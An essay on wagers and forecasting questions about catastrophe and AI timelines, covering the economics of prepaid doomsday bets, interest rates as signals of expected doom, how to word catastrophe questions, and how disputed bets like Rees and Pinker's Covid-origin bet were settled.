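Let p be the chance that the world ends before the deadline, r the yearly return on savings after inflation, and T the number of years. For each dollar received now, the pessimist owes two if the world survives. Covering a two-dollar debt due in T years takes 2/(1 + r)^T dollars today, and the pessimist expects to owe it with probability 1 − p. The pessimist therefore breaks even when

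> 1 = 2(1 − p)/(1 + r)^T, so p = 1 − (1 + r)^T/2.

The break-even probability is 50% if savings earn no return. If they earn 2% a year for 13 years, (1 + r)^T is about 1.29, and the break-even probability falls to 1 − 0.647, or about 35%.

Caplan called the bet primarily one that real interest rates would stay below 5.5% a year, the rate at which $100 doubles in 13 years. If he had saved the $100 instead, he could have used the savings only if the world survived, which is also the only case in which Yudkowsky repays him. The chance of doom affects both options equally, so Caplan only has to compare the returns. The bet therefore doesn't establish that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom by 2030 above 35% and Caplan put it below.

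Likewise, if Yudkowsky could borrow at a real rate below 5.5%, a loan would cost him less than the bet whenever he had to repay, however likely he thought doom was. The 35% figure is therefore informative only about a pessimist who couldn't get a cheaper loan or an optimist who would otherwise have spent the money.

### Colbourn's bets

Greg Colbourn, whose name Caplan spells "Colburn", has made several such deals. He supports PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024) describes the largest deal. Vasco Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay Grilo, or an organization he chooses, €20,000 plus inflation in January 2028.

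Colbourn had said that artificial general intelligence was zero to five years away and about 90% likely to lead to doom. Grilo guessed that the annual risk of extinction over the next ten years was one in ten million. Most of Grilo's past donations had gone to a fund that mainly supports AI safety, but he had come to think that animal welfare was a better cause, and he saw the bet as a way to give more to it later.

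Grilo calculated that he would break even if he could expect to receive 60% of the doubled repayment, and he expected to receive 90%. He assumed that his investments would otherwise earn 5% a year after inflation, or about 20% over the whole period, which makes the break-even share 1.20/2. This is the formula above applied to the optimist, except that the remaining 40% has to cover both the risk of extinction and the risk that Colbourn doesn't pay.

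In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan calls his 2026 bet with Colbourn a much better deal for him than the one with Yudkowsky, because his money will double in under four years. He adds that people who fear AI should think the opposite, since they should consider him more likely to lose now than in 2017. The table shows what each bet requires of the pessimist. The last two columns assume a 2% real return.

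| Optimist and pessimist | Paid first | Owed if humanity survives | Years | Equivalent real interest rate | Break-even probability | Yearly risk needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky | $100 | $200 | 13 | 5.5% | 35% | 3.3% |
| Grilo and Colbourn | €10,000 | €20,000 | 3.7 | 21% | 46% | 16% |
| Caplan and Colbourn | $250 | $500 | 3.6 | 21% | 46% | 16% |

The risk per year has to be about five times as high in the later bets. Someone who thought AI would probably kill everyone, but most likely in the 2040s, would have good reason to refuse those bets. So Caplan's remark that nobody else had tried to make the same bet with him is weak evidence about how many people expect extinction eventually.

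Colbourn's acceptance is also hard to interpret. He thought there was about a 50% chance that doom would come before he had to repay Grilo, which is close to the break-even point. But he thought that money given to PauseAI in 2024 would do far more good than twice as much in 2028, and that his investments would more than double if the world survived. Either belief could make the bet attractive to someone who thought doom was unlikely. He said his main motive was to show that he meant what he said, and he hoped the publicity would persuade others to take the risk seriously. One commenter thought it slightly bad to present a bet as a disagreement about facts when publicity is supposed to make up for the expected financial loss.

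### Default and locked-up money

The optimist in a prepaid bet lends money without security. A commenter on Grilo's post pointed out that a person who expects the world to end within four years has little selfish reason to protect a reputation, and might spend everything on preventing the disaster and worry about the debt later. Colbourn replied that using up common resources for short-term gain was the attitude that had caused the danger. He had considered offering his house as security but had heard from someone who had consulted a lawyer that a court would probably not enforce the contract.

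Setting the repayment aside would protect the optimist but defeat the purpose of the bet for the pessimist. At a 2% return, Colbourn would have needed to lock up about €18,600 to be sure of paying €20,000 in January 2028. In exchange, PauseAI received €10,000. Even counting that €10,000 as his, he would have had €8,600 less to use before the deadline than if he had never made the bet. A commenter told him he would do better to donate the money himself. A prepaid bet helps a pessimist only if they spend money they would otherwise have kept for after the deadline, which also makes them a risky debtor. Repaying out of later earnings avoids the problem if the optimist trusts the pessimist to earn enough.

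In *Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers*, the forum user bruce (2025) tried to make repayment easier to enforce. The deal begins with a $5,000 donation to PauseAI US. Separately, Colbourn promised gifts of $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, both adjusted for inflation, each due only if more than a billion biological humans are alive on that date. Ignoring interest, Colbourn breaks even if he expects to pay two-thirds of the total. The template frames the arrangement as a conditional gift, though bruce warns that this doesn't guarantee a court would enforce it. Splitting the repayment lets the donor learn in 2026 whether Colbourn pays, before the larger sum is due.

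Researchers can test belief in a doomsday date without leaving anyone in debt by offering believers a choice between money before the date and money after it. In *The economics of faith*, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2016) offered such choices, with varying amounts, to members of a group who expected the world to end on May 21, 2011. A person certain of the prophecy should prefer a few dollars before May 21 to any sum after it. Ordinary impatience explains little of that preference when the date is only weeks away. It could explain a lot over four years, so the same test would be less clear for a prediction of AI catastrophe that far ahead.

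### Small stakes and the value of money

A hundred dollars is too little to make either Caplan or Yudkowsky think harder about AI, and both have much more reputation than money at stake. Yudkowsky gains only $100 of spending if he is right, but newspapers can report that he lost a bet on the apocalypse if he is wrong. Larger stakes are possible, since bruce reports that Colbourn was looking for deals of $10,000 to $250,000. But larger stakes make default more likely, and few people will risk that much on a stranger's promise.

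Money might also buy little of value near the end. This weakens the bet but doesn't invalidate it, because the prepayment can be spent early. The bigger problem is that the world might survive and become very rich, making a dollar worth less to the person repaying it. If Yudkowsky expected a dollar in 2030 to be worth only 40% as much to him as a dollar in 2017, repaying $200 would be like repaying $80 in 2017, and he would gain from the bet even if he saw no risk of extinction. Accepting a prepaid bet can therefore reflect great optimism about AI as easily as fear of it.

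### Caplan's challenge to borrow

In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan writes that he has never met anyone worried about AI who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their final years. He thinks they obviously would if they took their own view seriously. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) explain the basic logic in an essay on financial markets and AI. If you think there is a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct next year, you expect to repay an average of only $5 on a $10 loan at zero interest, so you would want to borrow at any rate below 100%.

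How much to borrow depends on what happens if the world survives. Suppose a worker with no savings will earn $60,000 a year for 40 years and sees a 40% chance that everyone will die at the end of the fourth year. Suppose also that a 10% rise in spending is worth the same to this worker at any level of spending, and that banks charge no real interest. The best plan is to borrow $135,000 over the first four years, spending about $94,000 a year in that time and $56,000 a year afterward.

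So Caplan is right that a selfish pessimist should want to borrow a lot, but this worker needs a bank that will lend $135,000 without security and wait up to 36 years for repayment. Colbourn told commenters on Grilo's post that banks would not lend to him because he had no stable income. He could borrow only against his cryptocurrency, at about 10% interest, and a fall in its price could force him to sell. Even so, one commenter argued that a loan would have been better for him than the bet. By January 2028, a €10,000 loan would have grown to about €14,200 at 10% interest or about €16,700 at 15%, compared with the €20,000 plus inflation that he owes Grilo.

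People with savings can get much the same effect privately by putting less into their pensions. Some evidence suggests that people do respond to the risk of death in this way. Chow and colleagues cite a study in Malawi in which people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. They also cite research on Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited illness, in which people who learned early that they carried the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These people had a diagnosis, though, which is much harder to doubt than a forecast about AI.

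Many of those who warn about AI also want to prevent the disaster more than they want to enjoy the time left, and bankruptcy would make them less useful. That explains why they don't borrow for their own enjoyment, but it doesn't fully answer Caplan, because they could borrow to fund safety work. Chow and colleagues recommend this to philanthropists who expect transformative AI sooner than market prices imply. To answer Caplan, a pessimist who could borrow cheaply and had a good use for the money would need to explain why they still saved normally for retirement.

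### Interest rates as a measure of expected doom

If enough people expected the world to end, their borrowing should show up in the interest rates that everyone pays. Chow and colleagues made this argument in January 2023 with a standard equation:

> r = ρ + σg

The real interest rate (r) depends on how much people discount the future (ρ), how fast they expect the economy to grow (g), and how much they want to even out their spending over time (σ). The discount rate ρ includes their chance of dying. People who expect to die soon or become rich have little or no reason to save, so lenders become scarcer and interest rates rise.

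The 30-year real rate in the United States was 1.6% at the end of 2022. In the model that Chow and colleagues used, a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2027 would have added 13 percentage points to that rate. They concluded that either markets were rejecting such short timelines or investors were making a very large mistake.

Even if the model is right, interest rates would barely show whether investors expected AI to bring extinction or riches. The baseline case, which used Ajeya Cotra's probabilities for when transformative AI would arrive, predicted a rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if nobody expected such AI. Changing the chance that the AI would be misaligned and kill everyone from 0% to 100% raised the predicted rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

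A trader who foresees extinction also has trouble profiting from it. The obvious trade is to bet against long-term government bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. Chow and colleagues report that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had written about making this trade. But the trade makes money only if other investors change their minds while there is still time to spend the gains. Chow and colleagues concede that it would fail if AI killed everyone before the market could react. They note that borrowing to spend or donate now would still make sense, because it doesn't depend on anyone else being convinced. But a few thousand people borrowing more would not noticeably raise interest rates in a large economy, so rates can stay low even when some well-informed traders expect extinction.

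Later critics doubt that rates would rise even if investors expected transformative AI. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) quotes Nicholas Decker, who points out that growth can bring better goods as well as more of them. If a dollar will buy something far better in ten years, people may save more now, which lowers rates. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) gives the abstract of a paper by Caleb Maresca, who models an economy in which people differ from one another. In his baseline, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the risk-free rate falls to near zero.

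The evidence since 2022 fits the critics' view better. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) examined US government bond yields around 30 major AI releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases where Metaculus forecasters moved their predicted date for general AI earlier.

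On the standard theory, this would mean that faster AI progress either made investors expect slower consumption growth or lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points per release. "Extreme" covers both extinction and an end to scarcity, because money would lose its value in either. Andrews and Farboodi also consider explanations in which investors expect faster growth. For example, gains from AI may go mainly to wealthy people who save much of their income and buy safe bonds. Their data don't show which explanation is correct. Investors seem to take AI seriously, but economists disagree about which way bond yields should move in response, so the yields can't yet be used to estimate a probability of doom.

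### A nuclear bet that both sides forgot

Most catastrophes would leave people alive to settle a bet, so nobody has to pay in advance. EconLog (2024) describes a bet between one of its bloggers and Chris Koresko. Koresko would pay $25 if no nuclear attack anywhere in the world killed ten or more people before October 26, 2021. The blogger would pay $100 soon after any such attack. The usual odds calculation applies, and both sides break even if the probability of an attack is 25/(25 + 100), or 20%.

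The bet was void if either man died or became incapacitated. Koresko would have won if a distant city were attacked, but he might have received nothing if a war reached either man. The bet therefore tested beliefs about a limited attack better than beliefs about a global nuclear war.

No such attack happened, which favors a forecast of 5% over one of 20% by only 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2 to 1. Neither man mentioned the bet when it came due. More than two years later, Koresko wrote to concede, though he remembered the stake as a bottle of wine. The blogger thanked him and sent an address for the check. While writing about his win, the blogger noticed a clause that canceled the debt if neither man remembered the bet within two weeks of the due date, and he concluded that Koresko owed him nothing.

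## Writing the terms of a catastrophe question

The writer of a catastrophe question has to decide how much harm counts, when it must happen, what must have caused it, which source will settle the question, what replaces that source if it disappears, what happens if the evidence is unclear, and when the question closes for good. A careless choice on any of these can reverse the answer.

### The harm threshold

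In its 2022 Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked separately about catastrophe and extinction. Bridget Williams, who wrote up the biological questions with the institute, reports that catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of the humans alive at the beginning of a five-year period, and extinction meant a reduction of the world population to less than 5,000. The question on nuclear weapons used "more than 10%" instead of "at least 10%", a difference that would matter only if deaths could be counted exactly.

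The table applies these definitions to some real and imagined events, assuming a population of 8 billion for the imagined ones.

| Event | Approximate toll | Catastrophe? | Extinction by 2100? |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 0.3% of humanity | No | No |
| World War II | 3%, over six years | No | No |
| Black Death, 1347 to 1351 | 25 to 50 million in Europe alone, out of some 400 million people worldwide | Depends on the estimate | No |
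| A war and famine kill 850 million people in three years | 10.6% | Yes | No |
| Famines kill 150 million people a year for 20 years while births keep the population steady | 9.4% in any five years, 3 billion in total | No | No |
| A pandemic leaves 8,000 survivors | 99.9999% | Yes | No |
| A pandemic leaves 4,000 survivors, who later repopulate the Earth | 99.99995% | Yes | Yes |
| A virus makes everyone permanently infertile in 2027 but kills nobody | None | No | No |

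The infertility virus would eventually end humanity, but it counts as neither because the youngest people would be about 72 in 2100 and hundreds of millions would still be alive. The 20 years of famine don't count either, though they would kill more than three times as many people as the war, which does count.

Both definitions also leave out futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of their fate, which are a large part of what many AI-risk researchers fear. The institute's Josh Rosenberg explains in *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies* that it had wanted a definition of "existential catastrophe" closer to the philosopher Toby Ord's, which covers such futures. After several interviews with experts, the institute still struggled to find satisfying criteria for an "unrecoverable dystopia" or the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which are harder to measure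 than deaths.

A lower threshold gives forecasters more past cases to work from, but makes their answers less informative about extinction. For a disease that kills more than 1% of humanity within five years, the tournament's teams most often used a base rate of 0.3% to 0.35% a year, which implies a chance of 20% to 24% by 2100. Hardly any past cases meet a 10% threshold.

People who compare risk estimates often overlook differences in definitions and dates. Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics by 2120 at 3.3%, and the tournament's superforecasters put the risk of extinction from all pathogens by 2100 at 0.012%, about 275 times lower. Some of that gap comes from these differences.

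### Dates, causes and sources

"By 2030" can mean before the year starts or before it ends. A writer must also decide whether the deadline applies to the event or to the deaths it causes. In the tournament's nuclear question, the whole five-year period in which deaths were counted had to end before the resolution date. If a war broke out in December 2029 and most of its victims starved in 2031, it would not count for the 2030 version of the question.

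The nuclear question used a "but-for" test to determine the cause of the deaths. Nuclear weapons count as the cause if the deaths would have been extremely unlikely without their substantial involvement in the preceding year. Deaths from famine in a nuclear winter therefore count.

Lists of causes can have gaps. The tournament asked separately about biological attacks by states and by non-state actors, which it defined as individuals, groups or organizations without official ties to a government. An attack by an AI that released a pathogen on its own initiative might fit neither category. Williams suggests that experts may have had such routes in mind, since they estimated a higher overall risk than superforecasters did but gave similar answers about specific routes.

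The source that settles a question can disappear. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) asked when a contest for human-like chatbots would give its award for passing a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person. The contest had last run in 2019, and the question resolved as ambiguous. A catastrophe could also destroy the agency meant to count the dead. A fallback source helps only if the same event is unlikely to disable it, so a second ministry in the same capital is a poor choice. Caplan and Yudkowsky's bet has a fallback for its price index, but not for a missing judge.

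When the evidence is unclear, a question can default to No, become void, or resolve as a fraction. The tournament used fractions for its question on laboratory leaks. A panel of experts would judge every outbreak that killed at least 1,000 people, and an outbreak they gave a 30% chance of having started in a laboratory would count as 0.3 leaks. The experts then don't have to reach a yes-or-no verdict on a case like COVID-19, but forecasters are partly predicting what the experts will believe.

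A question's closing date has to leave time for an investigation, though no practical date would allow for every late admission. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed tainted meat, and Russia's president admitted the military's role only in 1992, after 13 years, which is longer than most forecasters would wait for a score.

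### A worked example

Suppose someone warns that an AI system will cause a mass-casualty disaster by 2030. "Casualties" can include the injured, so the writer counts deaths instead and sets the threshold at 1,000. A first draft might read:

> Will an AI system cause a disaster that kills at least 1,000 people before January 1, 2030? The government of the country where it happens will determine the cause and the death toll.

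Suppose an AI system that manages a power grid wrongly cuts off a city during a heat wave. The operators ignore an alarm, hospital generators fail, and 1,400 people die. The grid company blames the hospitals, and the draft question gives no way to choose between them. A but-for test removes the need to choose because several causes can pass it at once. But the heat would have killed some of these people even without the outage. If it would have killed 300, the AI error caused 1,100 deaths and the answer is Yes, but if it would have killed 700, the answer is No. The revised question therefore has to exclude deaths that would have happened anyway and specify which estimate to use when sources give a range.

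The but-for test is also too broad on its own. It would count the deaths if an army deliberately killed 1,000 people with AI-guided drones, or if a terrorist used a weapon he couldn't have made without a chatbot's help. Excluding deaths that the system's users intended fixes this.

Suppose that in November 2029 an AI system puts the wrong chemicals into a city's water. By New Year's Eve 700 people have died, another 500 die by spring, and doctors expect extra cancers for decades. The draft question would resolve No, even though the disaster happened before the deadline. The writer can fix this by applying the deadline to the start of the incident and then counting deaths for a set period. A twelve-month period would include the spring deaths and leave out most of the cancers. The astronomer Martin Rees and the psychologist Steven Pinker used a similar form in their bet on biological disasters,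 with a six-month period that could start as late as the last day of 2020.

The draft works worst when a government hides the facts. If a military AI system fires on a border town by mistake and kills 3,000 people, the government might blame a gas explosion and expel foreign reporters. The draft would let that government decide how the question resolves. Requiring a second official source wouldn't help much if its investigators can't enter the country. The terms need to let independent judges use satellite images, leaked records and outside estimates of the death toll, and disregard an official denial.

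With these repairs, the question becomes:

> Will an AI system cause at least 1,000 deaths in an incident that begins from January 1, 2027 through December 31, 2029? A death counts if it occurs within 12 months of the incident's start and the person would otherwise have lived through those 12 months. If credible estimates of the number of deaths differ, the judges use the median. The AI system must have taken or recommended an action without which these deaths would not have happened, though other causes may also have contributed. Deaths that the system's users intended do not count. Three judges from different countries, named before forecasting opens, may use any public evidence, and official findings do not bind them. If a judge dies, withdraws or cannot speak freely, the others choose a successor. If fewer than two remain, a university in a fourth country, named in advance, appoints a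 new panel. Each judge publishes a probability that the incident meets all these terms, and the question resolves Yes if the median is above 50% and No otherwise. The judges decide by December 31, 2031, and later evidence does not change the result.

The sixth term still favors low forecasts when a cover-up partly succeeds. Suppose the median judge thinks there is a 40% chance that AI killed the people in the border town. The question resolves No, which gives a 5% forecast a Brier score of 0.0025 and a 20% forecast a score of 0.04. If the outcome counted as 0.4 instead, the scores would be 0.1225 and 0.04, and the higher forecast would score better. Because the judges publish their probabilities, anyone can calculate the scores both ways. No wording of the question can correct for an incident that the government conceals so well that nobody outside suspects it.

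### Greenblatt's test of Anthropic's forecast

In March 2025 Anthropic wrote that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. It didn't give a test for this. In late 2025 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote one. He inferred that powerful AI should be able to do, almost without human help:

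- AI research and development, at least about as fast as it would go with human labor
- the remote scientific work of any one company or laboratory in most relevant fields
- the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely

Greenblatt would consider the forecast clearly false if AI obviously couldn't do any of these by the start of July 2027, a generous reading of "early 2027". If AI could automate AI research but not most office jobs, the forecast would be neither clearly false nor clearly true. He thought the test on AI research would be the easiest to judge, at least for AI company employees. Outsiders might have to wait if a company kept its best system secret.

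Anthropic hadn't given a probability either. "We expect" suggests more than 50%, but in its formal submission to the White House, the company said only that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Greenblatt assumed 50% for Anthropic and put his own probability at about 6%. With those figures, a failed forecast would favor him by a factor of 0.94/0.50, or 0.9 bits, and a successful one would favor Anthropic by a factor of 0.50/0.06, or 3.1 bits.

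To avoid waiting until mid-2027, Greenblatt also worked out earlier milestones that Anthropic should expect, mostly by compressing the timeline of *AI 2027*. Research engineers would work 1.8 times as fast in March 2026, almost three times as fast in June and five times as fast in September. By December, AI would do almost all research engineering. Greenblatt himself expected December 2026 to look roughly like March 2026 in this timeline. He said he would raise his probability of powerful AI by early 2027 to about 15% if the June milestone was met.

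It is hard to tell whether the June milestone was met. Lifland and colleagues cite an internal Anthropic survey from April 2026 in which the average estimate of the speedup was fourfold, already past the milestone. In August, Kokotajlo estimated a twofold speedup. Lifland and colleagues also cite a private estimate of 1.7 by Greenblatt, though it covers all labor in AI research, not just engineering. Depending on the estimate, Anthropic's timeline was either ahead of schedule or months behind.

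The evidence from November suggests faster progress. METR's estimates imply that AI was making overall progress at Anthropic about 70% faster. Greenblatt had written in 2025 that even making engineers ten times as fast might speed up AI progress by only about 70%. If both figures are right and measure the same thing, engineering was well past the September milestone. More likely, at least one is wrong, since METR's range was wide.

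In April 2026, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt raised his estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to slightly under 30%. Anthropic's leaders still expect powerful AI, but give less precise dates. In June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that it was likely if AI's scaling laws held for "only a year or two longer", which means mid-2027 to mid-2028. A reader of Redwood Research's post had guessed that the original forecast was an outdated company position that Anthropic would either update or quietly drop.

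The forecast was still open in early December 2026. Lifland and colleagues now expect automated AI researchers in 2027, which could be before or after July. If they arrived in October, Anthropic would have missed its date but been much closer than most of its critics.

Anthropic's safety policy also sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", and people already disagree about whether the company has met it. Overall progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must plausibly be the cause. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic told prospective investors it "may imminently meet" this threshold. From her reading of METR's report, Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Although the threshold is numerical, someone still has to choose the earlier period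 and decide how much of the speedup is due to AI.

### Tight criteria and trusted judges

Metaculus has tried to define general AI with specific tasks. Longterm Wiki's *When Will the First General AI System Be Devised* has a copy of the criteria from February 2026. A single system must pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to expose it as a machine. It must also assemble a detailed model Ferrari from written instructions, average at least 90% on a broad set of exam questions, and do well on a programming benchmark.

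A system could fail these tests for reasons that have little to do with danger. An AI that could automate every laboratory and office but had never controlled a robot would fail because of the model car. A judge in the Turing test could ask for something that AI companies forbid, and a refusal would reveal that the system was an AI. Metaculus has a separate question on "weakly general" AI, which includes a mathematics test for college applicants. That question requires the system's training data to contain fewer than ten such exams, so a model trained on most of the internet could answer everything correctly and still not qualify.

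A system could also meet the criteria without being what people meant by general AI. *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a play-money market on Manifold, gave a 76% chance that the criteria would be met by something the market's author wouldn't call AGI. Very few people had traded, so the figure means little, but the worry is reasonable, because a rigid system trained for these four tasks might pass them and be unable to learn a fifth.

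| Metaculus question | Median in October 2025 | Median in the second half of 2026 | Middle half of the later forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | October 2027 | September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 |
| General AI | June 2033 | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |

Metaculus still listed both questions as open in the second half of 2026. The date for general AI had moved forward by two and a half years, while the date for weakly general AI had barely changed, probably in part because the weaker question requires passing the kind of Turing test that would have won the Loebner silver medal. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* argues that this is the hardest of the question's four criteria. Nobody runs the contest anymore, so the forecast probably depends partly on when someone will organize a suitable test. Newspapers that report either date as "when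 AGI will arrive" omit these details.

Even under these criteria, Metaculus staff must decide whether a Turing test was well designed. The question can also resolve through a statement by the system's developers or a committee vote, according to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies the terms. This lets Metaculus resolve the question if nobody runs the test, but forecasters then also have to predict how the judges will use their discretion. Alexander (2026) complains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that Metaculus and the prediction markets are constantly "gaming resolution criteria".

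Having no criteria is worse. On September 6, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted "AGI has arrived", referring to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. The post wouldn't have counted as a developer's statement in settling the Metaculus question, because Nvidia didn't develop the model.

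*Long list of AI questions* leaves more to judgment by having a "resolution council" decide, for many of its questions, whether a loosely described event has happened. This keeps a question close to the actual worry, but someone has to recruit a council that is willing to do the work and that both sides trust. Two friends betting $100 can probably agree on a judge, but an AI company and a group that wants to shut it down may not. They would do better with a precise criterion that both consider slightly wrong.

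The writer of an important question can ask two versions of it, one resolved by fixed tests and the other by a panel that decides whether the feared event has happened. If forecasters give the two versions very different probabilities, they don't think the tests match the event, and the writer can look for better tests before the question resolves.

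## Settling disputed outcomes

Good terms prevent many disputes, but a bet can still depend on evidence that a government has hidden or that nobody collected. Someone then has to judge the bet on incomplete evidence, or it stays open. The origin of Covid-19 is a good test case because scientists still disagree about it, yet people have used at least three methods to settle bets on it.

### The bet between Rees and Pinker

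On Long Bets, Martin Rees predicted that a single case of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties within a six-month period beginning by the end of 2020. By "bioerror" he meant an accident as harmful as an attack. Steven Pinker bet against him in 2017, with $400 at stake for charity.

Pinker argued that any extreme event that has never happened before is unlikely. One of the few precedents he listed was the Soviet anthrax leak, whose cause the government hid for years, so the two bettors had some warning that the cause of a biological disaster might be hard to establish. But their terms dealt mainly with casualties, which health agencies would count, and gave nobody the job of deciding the cause.

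Covid-19 killed more than a million people in the second half of 2020 alone. Rees had worded his prediction to exclude natural pandemics, so the bet depended on where the virus came from. Rees had won if it escaped from the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studied bat coronaviruses in the city where the outbreak began, and Pinker had won if it passed to people from wild animals.

The bet came due in January 2021. *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees and Pinker, 2021) reports that most experts then favored an animal origin for Covid-19, which would have made Pinker the winner. Rees and Pinker agreed by email to wait because they couldn't rule out a lab leak. By June more people were taking that possibility seriously, and the two wrote that they might never be able to settle the bet.

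Rees and Pinker were free to wait. According to the Long Now Foundation's *The Rules of Long Bets*, a bet is over if both bettors are alive and agree on who won; otherwise, the foundation decides. Bettors pay their stakes at the start, so a loser can't refuse to pay. In *Long Term Bets*, the blogger jefftk recommends the site for people who trust each other very little, and a simple agreement by email for those who trust each other. But collecting the stakes in advance doesn't help determine who won. The foundation also allows no partial wins, reasoning that this forces bettors to write clear terms. Rees and Pinker's terms were unclear anyway, and the rule kept them from dividing the money according to how likely a leak seemed.

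Pinker (2024), in *Betting men*, a letter to the *Spectator*, explained that he and his opponent had eventually agreed to use a Metaculus question to settle their bet because its own terms were too vague. He didn't give the question's title, but it is almost certainly Metaculus' *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020), which asked whether at least two agencies would call a laboratory origin more likely than not. The science writer Matt Ridley, a friend of both men, described their 2022 agreement as having the same terms and deadline, with a list of 11 agencies. The question resolved No in January 2025, and Pinker won.

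### A verdict from silence

Ridley, who thinks a leak probably caused the pandemic, had objected a month earlier that the wrong man was about to win the bet because of bureaucratic inertia. He went through the 11 agencies and found that the US Centers for Disease Control and seven counterparts in Europe, Canada and Asia had taken no position. He expected nothing from China's agency, or from the World Health Organization, which he accused of doing what China wants. The last agency, Public Health England, no longer existed.

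Ridley also asked the bettors what they thought had happened. Rees said the odds had tilted toward a laboratory origin. Pinker was uncertain but put the chance of a leak at 60%. Rees lost the bet even though both men leaned toward the answer that would have made him the winner.

The agencies' silence was very weak evidence about the virus. Suppose there was a 10% chance that two of them would endorse a laboratory origin if it was true, and no chance if it was false. Someone who started at 60% should then have ended at

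> (0.6 × 0.9)/(0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4) ≈ 57%.

Metaculus forecasters seem to have understood this, since their final forecast on the question was 1%, far below most serious estimates of the chance of a leak.

Pinker accepted much of Ridley's point. He wrote that a scientist should weigh all the relevant evidence, while a bet needs a fixed criterion and a deadline, and that his win did not resolve the scientific question. This is a good argument for having a rule, but a weaker one for the rule the bettors chose, under which Pinker won if the agencies were silent. They could have required two agencies to endorse the same origin, whichever it was, and returned the stakes otherwise, but they would have had to persuade the Long Now Foundation to allow a bet with no winner.

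The result also depended on which officials counted. Metaculus' *By 2025, will a majority of US Intelligence Community organizations support* (2021) required a majority of American intelligence agencies, while Metaculus' *Will any body of the US federal government conclude that COVID-19 originated* (2021) required only one federal body. The background to Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2022, will the US Intelligence Community publicly state that* quotes an official statement from May 2021 that two intelligence agencies leaned toward an animal origin and one toward a laboratory accident. FactCheck.org's *Still No Determination on COVID-19 Origin* describes later reports that the Energy Department had also come to favor a leak. The question in the last row of the table is imaginary.

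| Who had to favor a laboratory origin | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At least two public health agencies | End of 2024 | No |
| A majority of US intelligence organizations | End of 2024 | No |
| Any body of the US federal government | End of May 2022 | Ambiguous |
| Any two US intelligence organizations | End of 2024 | Probably Yes |

If intelligence agencies had judged the bet instead of doctors, Rees would probably have won. The Ambiguous result points to another difficulty, which is deciding whether an agency that "leans" one way with low confidence has reached a conclusion.

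Later developments can't change who won the bet, but more officials have since changed their minds. *CIA now believes COVID most likely originated from a lab* (Klepper, 2025) reported the agency's new assessment less than four weeks after the deadline. The CIA had low confidence in it, and an intelligence agency's view wouldn't have counted anyway. *Animal spillover?* (Carlson, 2026) describes how the release of Anthony Fauci's pandemic diaries revived the argument in July 2026. Days later Ashish Jha, who had coordinated the Biden White House's Covid response, called a leak the most likely explanation, according to *This is Going to Surprise Some People* (Turley, 2026). *Bayesian Comparison of Covid Origins Hypotheses* (Weissman, 2026) calculates odds that strongly favor a research-related origin.

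### Two judges and $100,000

Bettors who don't want to wait for officials can hire their own judges. Rootclaim, a project founded by the Israeli entrepreneur Saar Wilf, estimates the probability that disputed claims are true. It starts from a base rate and multiplies the odds by a factor for each piece of evidence. Wilf offers to bet $100,000 on its conclusions, and if no future event will reveal the answer, the two sides debate in front of judges they both accept. Rootclaim concluded that Covid-19 came from a laboratory. Peter Miller, a programmer, bet $100,000, a large part of his wealth, that it didn't.

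Scott Alexander's *Practically-A-Book Review*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that the debaters then advertised for judges. They chose Will van Treuren, who had a background in bacteriology and immunology, and Eric Stansifer, an applied mathematician with experience in virology. Each judge received $5,000 for about 100 hours of work. The debate had three sessions, on the early cases, the virus's genes and how to weigh the evidence. In each, both sides had 90 minutes to make their case, followed by three hours of questions. The judges gave separate verdicts and could declare a draw.

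Miller had guessed that a fair judge would side with him 80% of the time. If the two judges' errors were independent, the chance that both would rule against him was 0.2², or 4%. But they would hear the same debate, and a bad performance could mislead both. If they always erred together, the chance was 20%, so the true figure was probably between 4% and 20%.

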